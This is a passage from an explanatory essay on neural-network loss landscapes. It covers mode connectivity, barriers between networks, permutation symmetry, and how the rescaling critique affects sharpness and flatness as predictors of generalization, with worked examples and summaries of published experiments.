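Every point on the curve ab = 1 computes the same function in the tiny network, but in the real networks the function changes along the path. Draxler and colleagues found that two of their deep networks had at most 70% of their misclassified test images in common. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network further along. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, averaging reduced test error as much as it did for the two ends, which would be impossible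 if the networks made the same mistakes. A curved low-loss path between two networks is therefore no evidence that they behave alike.

### Barriers between identical networks

A barrier can also separate two networks that compute exactly the same function. Suppose a network has two hidden ReLU units and must output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x)

Network A has w = (1, −1) and network B has w = (−1, 1), and both have a = (1, 1). Each computes |x| with zero loss. They differ only in which unit handles positive inputs. On the line between them, w₁ = 1 − 2α and w₂ = 2α − 1, so the output for both examples is |1 − 2α|. At the midpoint, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input and the mean squared error is 1. The barrier is therefore 1, even though A and B give the same output for every input. Swapping the two units of B turns it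 into A and removes the barrier.

A curved path can't avoid this barrier altogether. To get from A to B, w₁ has to pass through zero, where the remaining unit can respond to only one of the two examples, so the loss is at least ½. Draxler and colleagues point out that a spare unit removes the barrier. A third unit with outgoing weight zero can take on the incoming weight −1 without affecting the output. The second unit's outgoing weight can then move gradually to the third, which leaves the second unit free to change. Repeating these steps swaps the roles of the first two units, and the output stays |x| throughout. This may partly explain why larger networks have lower barriers.

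Hidden units can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing a network's output. This property is called permutation symmetry. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, so two training runs are unlikely to arrive at matching ones. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, therefore reordered the units of one network to match the other before interpolating. Their fastest method goes through the layers repeatedly, choosing for each layer the order that brings the two networks' weights closest together. This removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST and between wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it reduced the barrier by 67%. Barriers remained between ResNets of ordinary width.

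*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence shows only that each pair of trained networks has some reordering that connects it. Different pairs may need different reorderings, so this is a weaker claim than that all trained networks lie in one basin after reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering connects, though ordinary training wouldn't find them. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in the simple case of linear networks with invertible weight matrices and at least two units per hidden layer, reordering is enough to put any two minima on the same connected set, although the path between them need not be straight.

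Reordering hidden units also can't remove every barrier between networks that compute the same function. The tiny network has only one hidden unit, so there is nothing to reorder, but there is still a barrier between the settings (2, ½) and (½, 2), which differ only by rescaling.

Networks that share the early part of training can usually be joined by a low-loss straight line without reordering their neurons. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes 110-layer ResNets trained together on CIFAR-100 up to some epoch and then separately, with the data in different orders. The later the split, the lower the loss on the line between the final networks, but the loss could be low even when the split came early in training. The paper also argues that training stays effectively confined to one part of the low-loss region even when no rise in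 loss separates that part from the rest. If so, a low-loss path between two solutions doesn't mean that training can easily move from one to the other.

### Text classifiers with different strategies

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are not always linearly connected, even though they share far more than a few epochs of training. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found exceptions in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They examined copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that differed only in the order of the training data and, on most tasks, the initial weights of the final layer. One hundred copies had been fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

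A model can do well on this task by answering "follows" whenever the two sentences share the same words. This shortcut fails on "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The HANS diagnostic set contains many such pairs, and a model that relied only on shared words would score 0% on them.

Juneja and colleagues grouped the models using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. If the loss along a line goes 1.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 1.0, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.3 because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the middle. They computed the gap on ordinary MNLI validation data, without using HANS, and the models fell into two groups.

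| | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS pairs with shared words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

A half-point difference in ordinary accuracy came with a threefold difference on the diagnostic pairs. Sharpness, measured with the formula of Keskar and colleagues, predicted the HANS score much less accurately. The groups also appeared when Juneja and colleagues used only the training loss. When they tried to align the models with the method from *Git Re-Basin*, it left the units in their original order, so misordered units probably don't explain the barriers.

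The other tasks give weaker support. Among 100 models that judged whether two questions were duplicates, the two groups had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.879 and 0.872 on ordinary data and 0.436 and 0.424 on a diagnostic set. The difference was larger on the ordinary data relative to the spread within the larger group, so the barrier may have reflected differences in general quality more than in strategy. Among 48 models that judged whether sentences were grammatical, a single outlier accounted for all the substantial barriers. It did better than the rest on unfamiliar kinds of sentences, but one model is weak evidence.

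Plain distance between the weights also predicted behaviour strongly, so the barriers may partly reflect how far apart the models had moved. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but more pretraining, they found barriers of similar size and no clear groups. For fine-tuned copies of one model, a barrier is a good reason to look for a difference in behaviour, but establishing one requires a diagnostic test.

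### Image classifiers that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) used the training data to make networks behave differently. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, at a position that depended on the class, so that a network could classify an image by the box alone. They trained some networks on images with boxes and others on images without. They define two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their loss unaffected. Moving the box at random greatly reduced the accuracy of a network trained with boxes but did not affect one trained without.

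Loss rose to a barrier along the straight line between the two kinds of network, even after reordering their neurons, but a simple curve of low loss joined them. Lubana and colleagues show that with enough parameters some low-loss path always exists, however different the networks' mechanisms, but their proof doesn't guarantee that the path is simple. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path exists, even after accounting for symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms. They showed this for a simplified network with one hidden layer, and their larger experiments are consistent with it.

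The condition about symmetries is hard to check. Failing to find a good reordering doesn't prove that none exists, as Ainsworth and colleagues stress, and there are too many orderings to try them all. Lubana and colleagues think symmetries other than reordering are unlikely to matter for networks trained with SGD. Ainsworth and colleagues are less sure, because the narrow networks they couldn't connect had all trained in much the same way. Nearly every pair of independently trained networks has a barrier on the unaligned line, so that barrier is almost no evidence that the two networks behave differently. A barrier that remains after alignment is better evidence, but it could also mean that the search missed a good reordering.

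In a more practical set of experiments, Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their originals and kept responding to the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped depending on the box. They also tried connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately creates a barrier between the new network and the old one and trains the new network to represent images with and without a box in the same way. The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, for networks whose original training data had boxes in 60% of images.

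| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Usual box, wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

The three networks look equivalent in the first column, but the first two still follow the box when it contradicts the image. The barrier only partly explains the result in the third row, because the other part of the method directly trains the network to ignore the box. Lubana and colleagues found that both parts were important. The barrier pushes the network towards a different mechanism, and the other part determines which one.

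### Different behaviour without a barrier

The fruit models show why a missing barrier proves so little. Their predictions are linear in the weights, so averaging the weights of two models averages their predictions. The midpoint of (½, ½) and (1.5, −0.5) is (1, 0), which predicts 1.0 for the red, hard fruit, halfway between the two models' predictions of 0.5 and 1.5. Both models are right on the training data, so their average is too. With the usual loss functions, the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the two losses, so there can be no barrier whenever averaging weights averages predictions, whatever the two models do on other inputs.

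Wide networks come close to this condition. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that sufficiently wide networks are linearly connected without any reordering if one rescales the merged network's outputs before converting them to probabilities. The merged network's output then matches that of an ensemble, which combines the two networks' predictions. An ensemble can do well even if its members disagree, so two networks can be linearly connected in this way without computing the same function.

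In a similar case from *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of CIFAR-100, one with mostly the first fifty classes and the other with mostly the last fifty. After they reordered one network's units to match the other's, a network on the line between the two had a lower test loss across all 100 classes combined than either one, even though training had given the two different strengths.

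Even the text classifiers varied a lot within a group. In the larger MNLI group, the standard deviation of accuracy on the HANS pairs was 11 percentage points, so models at about 19% and 41% were both typical. Juneja and colleagues also followed a curved path between two models, one from each group. Along this path, the loss on ordinary MNLI data stayed almost constant, but the loss on the HANS pairs rose to a peak.

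## Sharpness and the rescaling argument against it

Sharpness describes a single solution, unlike a barrier, which relates two. The term "sharpness" refers to several quantities, and people often switch between them without saying so. Dinh and colleagues examined four of these quantities in ReLU networks and proved that three can be enormous for a function that generalizes well, and that the fourth is infinite for practically every solution.

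### Four measures

Two of the measures come from the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The two measures can rank solutions differently. In a network with 1,000 parameters, a solution with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in the rest has a λ_max of 100 and a trace of 100. A solution with a curvature of 1 in every direction has a λ_max of 1 but a trace of 1,000.

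Another measure is the worst loss within a ball of fixed radius r around the solution θ:

max [L(θ′) − L(θ)] / (1 + L(θ)), over all θ′ within distance r of θ

This is close to the formula Keskar and colleagues used, but with a ball instead of a box. For small r it is about λ_max r² / (2(1 + L(θ))), so it mostly reflects the direction of greatest curvature.

The remaining measure is the volume of the connected region containing every point that can be reached from the solution without the loss rising by ε or more. A larger volume means a flatter solution. Dinh and colleagues took this definition from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description of a flat minimum.

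In the fruit model, the curvatures are 10 and 0, so λ_max and the trace are both 10. The loss rises by at most 5r² within a distance r. The low-loss region is a strip along an endless valley, so its area is infinite.

### What rescaling does to the Hessian

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and write θ₁ for the weights that enter the units and θ₂ for the weights that leave them. For any positive number α, rescaling is the map

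T_α(θ₁, θ₂) = (αθ₁, α⁻¹θ₂)

The network's output stays the same for every input, so L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, α⁻¹θ₂). Differentiating both sides twice gives

H(T_α(θ)) = D H(θ) D

where D is a diagonal matrix with α⁻¹ in the first-layer positions and α in the second-layer positions. Rescaling therefore divides the second derivatives among first-layer weights by α², multiplies those among second-layer weights by α², and leaves the mixed ones alone.

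Rescaling can therefore make λ_max arbitrarily large. At a minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, at least one diagonal entry γ is positive. Suppose it belongs to a first-layer weight, so that rescaling turns it into γ/α². The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so with γ = 1 and α = 0.01, λ_max is at least 10,000. The trace is at least as large as λ_max, so it has no upper limit either. Dinh and colleagues proved that in deeper networks, rescaling can push all but n of the non-zero eigenvalues above any chosen value, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

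The worst-loss measure fails more visibly. Rescaling can shrink the first layer until its weights have norm r and enlarge the second layer to keep the network's outputs the same. A ball of radius r around the new weights then contains a point where the first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at least the loss at that point. Dinh and colleagues could not show a similar problem for a version of the measure that searches only a random subspace.

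The volume measure of flatness is the size of the connected region around a solution in which the loss stays within ε of its starting value. This region contains a small box around the solution. Rescaling maps the box to another place where the loss is just as low and multiplies its volume by α^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. The copies all belong to the same connected region because α can change gradually. If the layers differ in size, some choice of α makes the box's volume as large as you like. If they are the same size, every copy has the same volume, and infinitely many copies fit without overlapping. The region's volume is therefore infinite unless one of the layers is entirely zero, in which case the network computes a constant. Every other solution is equally flat by this measure. Weighting the volume by a probability distribution over the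 weights makes it finite.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original argument is less vulnerable to rescaling than this suggests, if we count bits over a fixed range of weights. In a network with one weight per layer, rescaling widens the box in one direction by the same factor that it narrows it in the other, so the number of bits stays the same. If the layers have different numbers of weights, the box can grow in volume, but only until the weights leave the fixed range.

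### A network with two weights

With a factor of ½ for convenience, the loss of the tiny network from earlier is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

At any solution, ab = 1. The second derivative is b² with respect to the weight a and a² with respect to the weight b, and the mixed derivative is 1. The Hessian therefore has eigenvalue 0 along the valley of solutions and a² + b² across it.

| Measure | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
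|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst rise in loss within distance 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Area of the connected low-loss region | infinite | infinite |

The two settings compute the same function, yet the second is fifty times sharper by the Hessian measures.

The trace can't go below 2, though. Every rescaling of this solution has the form a = t, b = 1/t, and

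t² + 1/t² = (t − 1/t)² + 2

The minimum is 2, at t = 1, whichever copy we start from. It depends on the function, so if the target were 12 instead of 1, the minimum would be 24.

The same happens with whole layers. Let P be the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for the first layer and Q the sum for the second. After rescaling, the trace is P/α² + Qα². Rescaling can therefore make any solution as sharp as we like, by taking α toward zero or infinity, but it can't flatten the solution enough to bring the trace below 2√(PQ).

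*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) studies this floor in networks with one hidden layer, where each unit can have its own α. For ReLU units with incoming weights of length 1, it shows that the smallest possible trace is roughly √d times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights, where d is the number of inputs. A function has a low floor if the network can produce it without large outgoing weights. Settings that are not rescalings of each other can also compute the same function, so the minimum must be taken over every setting that computes the function to be a property of the function alone.

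### Changing the coordinates

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes rescaling from a general change of coordinates, two operations that many discussions of flatness treat as the same. Rescaling moves a network to another point in the same landscape, while a general change of coordinates keeps the network where it is and changes the shape of the landscape around it.

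Suppose a loss has two minima, at w = 1/8 and w = 8, each with a curvature of 1. Now describe the same positive weight by its cube root v, so that w = v³. At a minimum, the new curvature is the old one times the square of dw/dv = 3v². The minimum at w = 1/8 now has a curvature of about 0.56, and the one at w = 8 has a curvature of 144. Nothing about the two networks has changed, but one now looks about 250 times sharper than the other. With many parameters, the rule is

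H_new = Jᵀ H J

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones. Dinh and colleagues point out that by choosing the coordinates, one can turn sharp minima into flat ones and flat ones into sharp ones. There is no floor in this case.

Kristiadi and colleagues trace the inconsistency to an unstated choice of metric G, the rule for measuring the length of a step. Whether a curvature counts as large depends on this rule. In ordinary coordinates G is the identity matrix, so people leave it out of the formula and then forget to convert it when they change coordinates. If they instead compute the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H and convert G along with H, the eigenvalues are the same in all coordinates. In the cube-root example, the metric and the curvature at w = 8 both become 144, so their ratio is still 1.

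This makes the measurement consistent, but it doesn't determine which metric to start with. It also doesn't solve the rescaling problem, since the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same space with the same metric, and their traces are still 2 and 100.01. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) argues instead that curvature should change with the coordinates, and that the mistake is to compare flatness across two parameter spaces as though they were one. On this view, a statement about flatness is incomplete unless it specifies the coordinates, just as a speed is incomplete without a frame of reference.

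### Confident networks look flatter

Sharpness also depends on how large a network's outputs are. Most classifiers minimize the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the correct label's score minus the other label's score. The second derivative of the loss with respect to s is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the network is nearly certain.

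For a classifier with a single weight and s = wx, on an example with x = 1, setting w = 2 gives a p of 0.88 and a curvature of 0.105. Setting w = 10 gives a p of 0.99995 and a curvature of 0.000045. The second classifier gives every input the same label as the first, but it is over 2,000 times flatter. Unlike rescaling, increasing w changes the function, because it changes the probabilities, but the classification accuracy stays the same.

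Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argued that weight decay should lead deep networks to sharper solutions, even though engineers use it to improve test accuracy. When the loss is low, the Hessian is roughly a polynomial in the weights times an exponential that shrinks as the outputs grow. The exponential dominates, so keeping the weights small, as weight decay does, should make the Hessian larger.

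His simplest test used logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers, on MNIST.

| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Mean eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

The loss of this classifier is convex, so the runs can't have ended in different basins. In a network with one hidden layer, weight decay raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.7% and also increased the largest eigenvalue. These differences in sharpness are modest, but Granziol also reports a much larger one. When a 16-layer convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-100, an adaptive optimizer that averaged its weights reached higher test accuracy than SGD, and its solution was 30 times sharper.

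One weakness of such comparisons is that weight decay also stops the training loss from falling as far, so the solutions don't have equal loss. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, show how much this can matter within one run. They trained a network for another 1,000 epochs after it had fitted all its MNIST training images by epoch 140. Its labels for the training and test images stayed the same, while the cross-entropy and the sharpness both kept falling. A difference in sharpness between one network at epoch 140 and another at epoch 1,000 may therefore only reflect how long each one trained.

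Newer experiments point in the same direction as Granziol's results. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained several kinds of image classifier with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that minimizes the worst loss within a small radius of the current parameters. Networks trained with these techniques often ended up sharper and often did better on test data. This was true even of SAM, and also with measures designed to resist rescaling. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharper solutions reflect more complex functions. Output scale may also be part of the explanation, since a measure that resists rescaling can still depend on the network's confidence. Among networks trained without any of these techniques, however, flatter ones had smaller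 gaps between training and test performance.

Shoham and colleagues (2025) find in *Flatness After All?* that a Hessian-based measure can still reliably estimate the generalization gap for models that aren't overly confident. This would be expected if confidence distorts the measurement without making it useless.

### From "can be manufactured" to "explains nothing"

Dinh and colleagues concluded that the claim about flat minima cannot be applied without further context. Bennett (2026), in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, draws a much stronger conclusion. He notes that a change of parameters can make any minimum a hundred times sharper without altering any prediction. He argues that geometry "cannot be the cause of anything" if a change of parameters can create it.

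The argument is that rescaling can change a network's sharpness without changing its predictions, and test error depends only on the predictions, so sharpness can't be what makes a network generalize. This is right for a network that has finished training, because rescaling it to a flatter copy won't improve its test error.

Bennett proposes that generalization really depends on weakness, which is roughly how much a learned function leaves open. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) defines weakness formally. A vocabulary is a set of basic facts, and a statement is any set of these facts that can all hold at once. The weakness of a statement is the number of statements that contain it, including itself. If the vocabulary has three compatible facts, A, B and C, then the statement {A} has a weakness of 4, because {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C} contain it. The statement {A, B} has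 a weakness of 2. Among the rules that fit the examples so far, a learner should pick the weakest, meaning the one that commits to the least. Bennett proves that no other criterion lets a learner generalize from fewer examples if all tasks expressible in the vocabulary are equally likely.

Weakness doesn't change under rescaling, since it depends on what the network does and not on its weights, but it depends on the vocabulary. Suppose A and B can't both hold, and the only other fact, C, is compatible with A but not with B. Then {A} has a weakness of 2 and {B} has a weakness of 1. If we replace C with a fact that is compatible with B but not with A, the order reverses. So one can change weakness too, by choosing the vocabulary. Bennett answers that the learner's physical make-up fixes its vocabulary. That seems reasonable to me, but a defender of flatness can make the same reply about coordinates,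 because the training algorithm fixes those.

The experiments are also less one-sided than the conclusion. Bennett compared 100 networks with identical architecture and training on MNIST. The rank correlation with generalization was +0.374 for weakness and −0.226 for sharpness, so sharper networks tended to generalize worse, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. Weakness was the better predictor, but neither correlation is strong. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the correlation for weakness was +0.384.

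He also reports that a generalization advantage linked to batch size shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 MNIST training images to 0.02% with 60,000. He infers that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder, not a cause. This doesn't follow, because with enough data nearly all the solutions that training can find agree on the test images, leaving little for any preference among them to explain. A preference for weak functions should lose its effect for the same reason.

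### Training uses particular coordinates

Sharpness makes no difference to a finished network, but it can affect which function training finds. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle where the largest curvature exceeds 2/0.1, or 20. The two-weight network can settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, but not at (10, 0.1), where each step multiplies a small error by about nine. If the target is 12, the curvature is at least 24 at every solution, so gradient descent with this learning rate can't settle on the correct function. In this example, whether training can settle on a function depends on the minimum curvature over all rescalings, which is a property of the function itself.

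Granziol points out that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the Hessian, and can make a small non-zero gradient as large as one likes. If sensitivity to rescaling made the Hessian irrelevant, it would make the gradient irrelevant too, yet gradient descent works. Training runs in one set of coordinates, and its path depends on them.

Whether training reaches the sharpened copies depends partly on the optimizer. With very small steps, gradient descent on the two-weight loss keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts with a much larger than b ends that way, possibly at (10, 0.1). *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that when the gradients stay noisy, SGD instead drifts along the valley to a point where the noise in the two layers balances. In the simplest case this is where a² = b², which for the two-weight network is also the flattest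 copy. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of symmetries and finds that the end point along these directions doesn't depend on where training started.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a real network. Long after it had fitted 500 MNIST images, they rescaled its layers by a factor of 5.9 and kept training. The sharpness shot up, then quickly fell. The steep gradients briefly pushed training accuracy below 100%, but the network soon returned to almost the same function. Zhang and colleagues call the rescaled region "unnatural", and since SGD leaves the sharp copy so quickly, we can learn little from it about the solutions people actually get.

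Training can produce networks that compute the same function with weights of very different sizes, though it takes an unusual training schedule. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) considers networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall size of their weights, as can happen with normalization layers. It proves that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay makes exactly the same predictions at every step as another run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can grow by orders of magnitude in one of these runs while test error stays the same.

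### Good sharp solutions and bad flat ones

The hypothesis that flat solutions generalize is a claim that flatness is sufficient for generalization, so a counterexample must be a flat solution that generalizes badly. A sharp solution that generalizes well shows only that flatness isn't necessary. Ordinary rescaling can produce any number of sharp solutions that generalize well, but it is much worse at producing flat ones that generalize badly, because it can't reduce a solution's sharpness below a floor.

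Vardhan and colleagues show how much the floor can matter. Their inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. Networks that fit the training data with hidden units nearly perpendicular to those directions generalize badly and need large outgoing weights to fit the labels. With ReLU units and n training examples, even the flattest rescaled copies of these networks have a trace at least roughly √n times the smallest possible. If the labels have very little noise and a small network can reproduce them closely, every solution near the minimum trace generalizes. In experiments with 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the flattest solution generalized on most of the problems the theory covers, but not for ReLU units when the labels depended on a single direction.

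Results differ for other data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found two-layer ReLU networks that are as flat as possible and still fail to generalize. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, proved that flat minima can generalize poorly even when the loss is convex. Vardhan and colleagues reply that both constructions rely on inputs that take only two values, such as 0 and 1, and that the proofs would fail for normally distributed inputs. This limits where the counterexamples apply, but it also means that the link between flatness and generalization depends on the data.

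In some architectures, multiplying a group of weights by c leaves the output unchanged and therefore divides their curvatures by c². Making these weights larger can then make a solution as flat as desired in those weights, however badly it generalizes. Dinh and colleagues proved this for weight normalization, a common way of storing a weight vector as a length and a direction.

Training can also find flat solutions that generalize badly, without any rescaling. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) reports that on small arithmetic tasks, SAM without weight decay produced very flat networks that had only memorized their training examples. These networks are better evidence against flatness as a predictor of generalization than any rescaled copy, because an ordinary training method produced them.

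## Sharpness measures that survive rescaling, and how well they predict test error

Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its outputs. Researchers have therefore proposed several sharpness measures that account for the size of the weights, and these give the same value at both settings of the two-weight network. Each measure is still sensitive to some other change that leaves the outputs the same, and the measures have had mixed success in predicting test error.

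### Adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness is the rise in loss when each weight changes by a fraction of its own size. Kwon and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested it on a large scale. The version they relied on most is

max [L(w + δ) − L(w)], over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight i

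With ρ = 0.002, each weight can move by up to 0.2% of its size. The measure is computed on small batches of training examples and averaged over them. An average-case version draws each weight's change δᵢ from a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| and takes the mean rise in loss.

For small ρ, both measures at a minimum of the loss depend on the scaled Hessian, whose entries are |wᵢ| Hᵢⱼ |wⱼ|. The average-case measure is ½ρ² times its trace. The worst-case measure is ½ρ² times its largest eigenvalue if the limit applies to the overall length of the vector of relative changes rather than to each change separately.

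In the two-weight network, scaling changes the Hessian's diagonal entries from b² and a² to a²b², and its mixed entries from 1 to ab. Since ab = 1, all four scaled entries are 1, so the trace and the largest eigenvalue are both 2. This holds at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the ordinary trace at (10, 0.1) is 100.01.

A sharpness measure is unaffected by rescaling if the change it allows to each weight scales in proportion to that weight. Every perturbed version of the rescaled network is then a rescaled copy of some perturbed version of the original, with the same loss. This holds for any rescaling that leaves the function unchanged, whether it acts on whole layers or single units. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general form of such rescalings for networks with one hidden layer. If multiplying a unit's input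 by c multiplies its output by cᵖ, the function stays the same when the incoming weights are multiplied by c and the outgoing weight is divided by cᵖ. For ReLU units, p is 1. Reordering the units, the other symmetry of these networks, doesn't change even the sharpness computed from the ordinary Hessian, because it only reorders the matrix's rows and columns.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the network's confidence. For the one-weight classifier from the previous section, the scaled curvature is 0.42 at w = 2 and 0.0045 at w = 10. The more confident classifier still looks about 90 times flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues deal with this by logit normalization. A classifier's logits are its scores for the K classes before it converts them to probabilities, and the method divides them by their standard deviation across classes:

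f̃(x) = f(x) / √( (1/K) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − f_avg(x))² )

After normalization, the logits (2, 0, −2) and (20, 0, −20) both become about (1.22, 0, −1.22), so multiplying the output layer by a constant no longer has an effect. The drawback is that the measured sharpness is that of a modified network.

### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the question of why flatness in the weights should have anything to do with new inputs. They pick one layer with weight matrix W and call the signals that enter it the features φ(x). The rest of the network only receives the product Wφ(x), and

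W(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (W + WA)φ(x)

for any matrix A. Changing the features of every training example by A therefore has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by WA. If new inputs have features close to those of the training examples, robustness to such weight changes implies robustness to new inputs.

Averaging over random rotations A gives their measure, relative flatness. Despite its name, larger values mean sharper solutions:

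κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · tr(H_{s,t}), summed over all pairs of rows s and t of W

Here ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ is the scalar product of rows s and t, and H_{s,t} is the block of the Hessian that holds the second derivatives with respect to one weight from each row. In the two-weight network, each layer is a single number, so κ = a²b² = 1 for either layer at every solution.

The fruit models have identical Hessians, but κ multiplies the trace by the squared length of the weights, which gives 5 for (½, ½) and 25 for (1.5, −0.5). For a linear model with squared error, κ is always a constant times the squared length of the weights, the penalty that weight decay uses. So relative flatness distinguishes these models only by assuming that smaller weights are better. Whether that assumption holds for the red, hard fruit depends on what those fruit are actually like.

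The theory requires that the training examples be representative and that the correct label stay the same when the features change slightly. Petzka and colleagues tested the second condition on artificial data, using 100 random datasets of 500 examples for each degree of separation between the classes. The further apart the classes were, the better relative flatness correlated with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance. When nearby points had different labels, the correlation disappeared.

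Rescaling whole layers or most single units leaves κ unchanged. Rescaling a unit that produces a feature does change κ, because making the feature larger and its outgoing weights smaller changes the scalar products. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first standardizing each feature by its spread over the training data. The value still depends on the chosen layer and on the network's confidence.

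A recent case shows how easily such a property can get lost in practice. For the last layer of a classifier, researchers have replaced κ with an upper bound that is easier to compute. For one example with features h and class probabilities p, the bound is

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exact κ also stays the same, because it depends only on differences between rows, but the bound changes. With one feature and two classes, shifting the weights from (1, −1) to (11, 9) raises ‖W‖² from 2 to 202 and the bound by a factor of 101. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the bound solves the problem.

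In ordinary training the distortion may be small. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected bound started 10% to 12% above the corrected one, and weight decay then narrowed the gap. But setting one class's weights to zero, a common textbook convention, doubles the uncorrected bound on average. The corrected bound is also loose, and was over 100 times the exact κ in small transformers that had learned modular addition. Shifts also distort adaptive sharpness, because they change the size of each weight without changing the Hessian.

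Opazo found a separate error in a published formula that used the bound to calculate how far an input can move before its loss rises by a given amount. The formula assumed that the gradient is zero for each training example, but at a minimum of the training loss only the average gradient has to be zero. Suppose a dataset has three identical inputs, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best prediction gives label 1 a probability of ⅔, so the gradient is not zero for any of the examples. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss of an example with label 1 by 0.00232, over 210 times the formula's limit. So even a perfectly invariant curvature measure can be a poor guide to the loss on an individual input.

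### Geodesic sharpness

Transformers have symmetries that go beyond rescaling individual weights. An attention layer compares pieces of its input using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which affect the comparison only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing them with W_Q A and W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Adaptive sharpness accounts for this change when A rescales each coordinate separately, but not when A mixes coordinates.

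Correcting for rescaling can create a false difference in sharpness, as it does for a score s = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ with loss ½(s − 1)². When q = k = (1, 0), the score is 1 and the trace of the scaled Hessian is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives q = k ≈ (0.71, 0.71), which leaves the score at 1 but lowers the scaled trace to 1. The ordinary trace is 2 in both cases.

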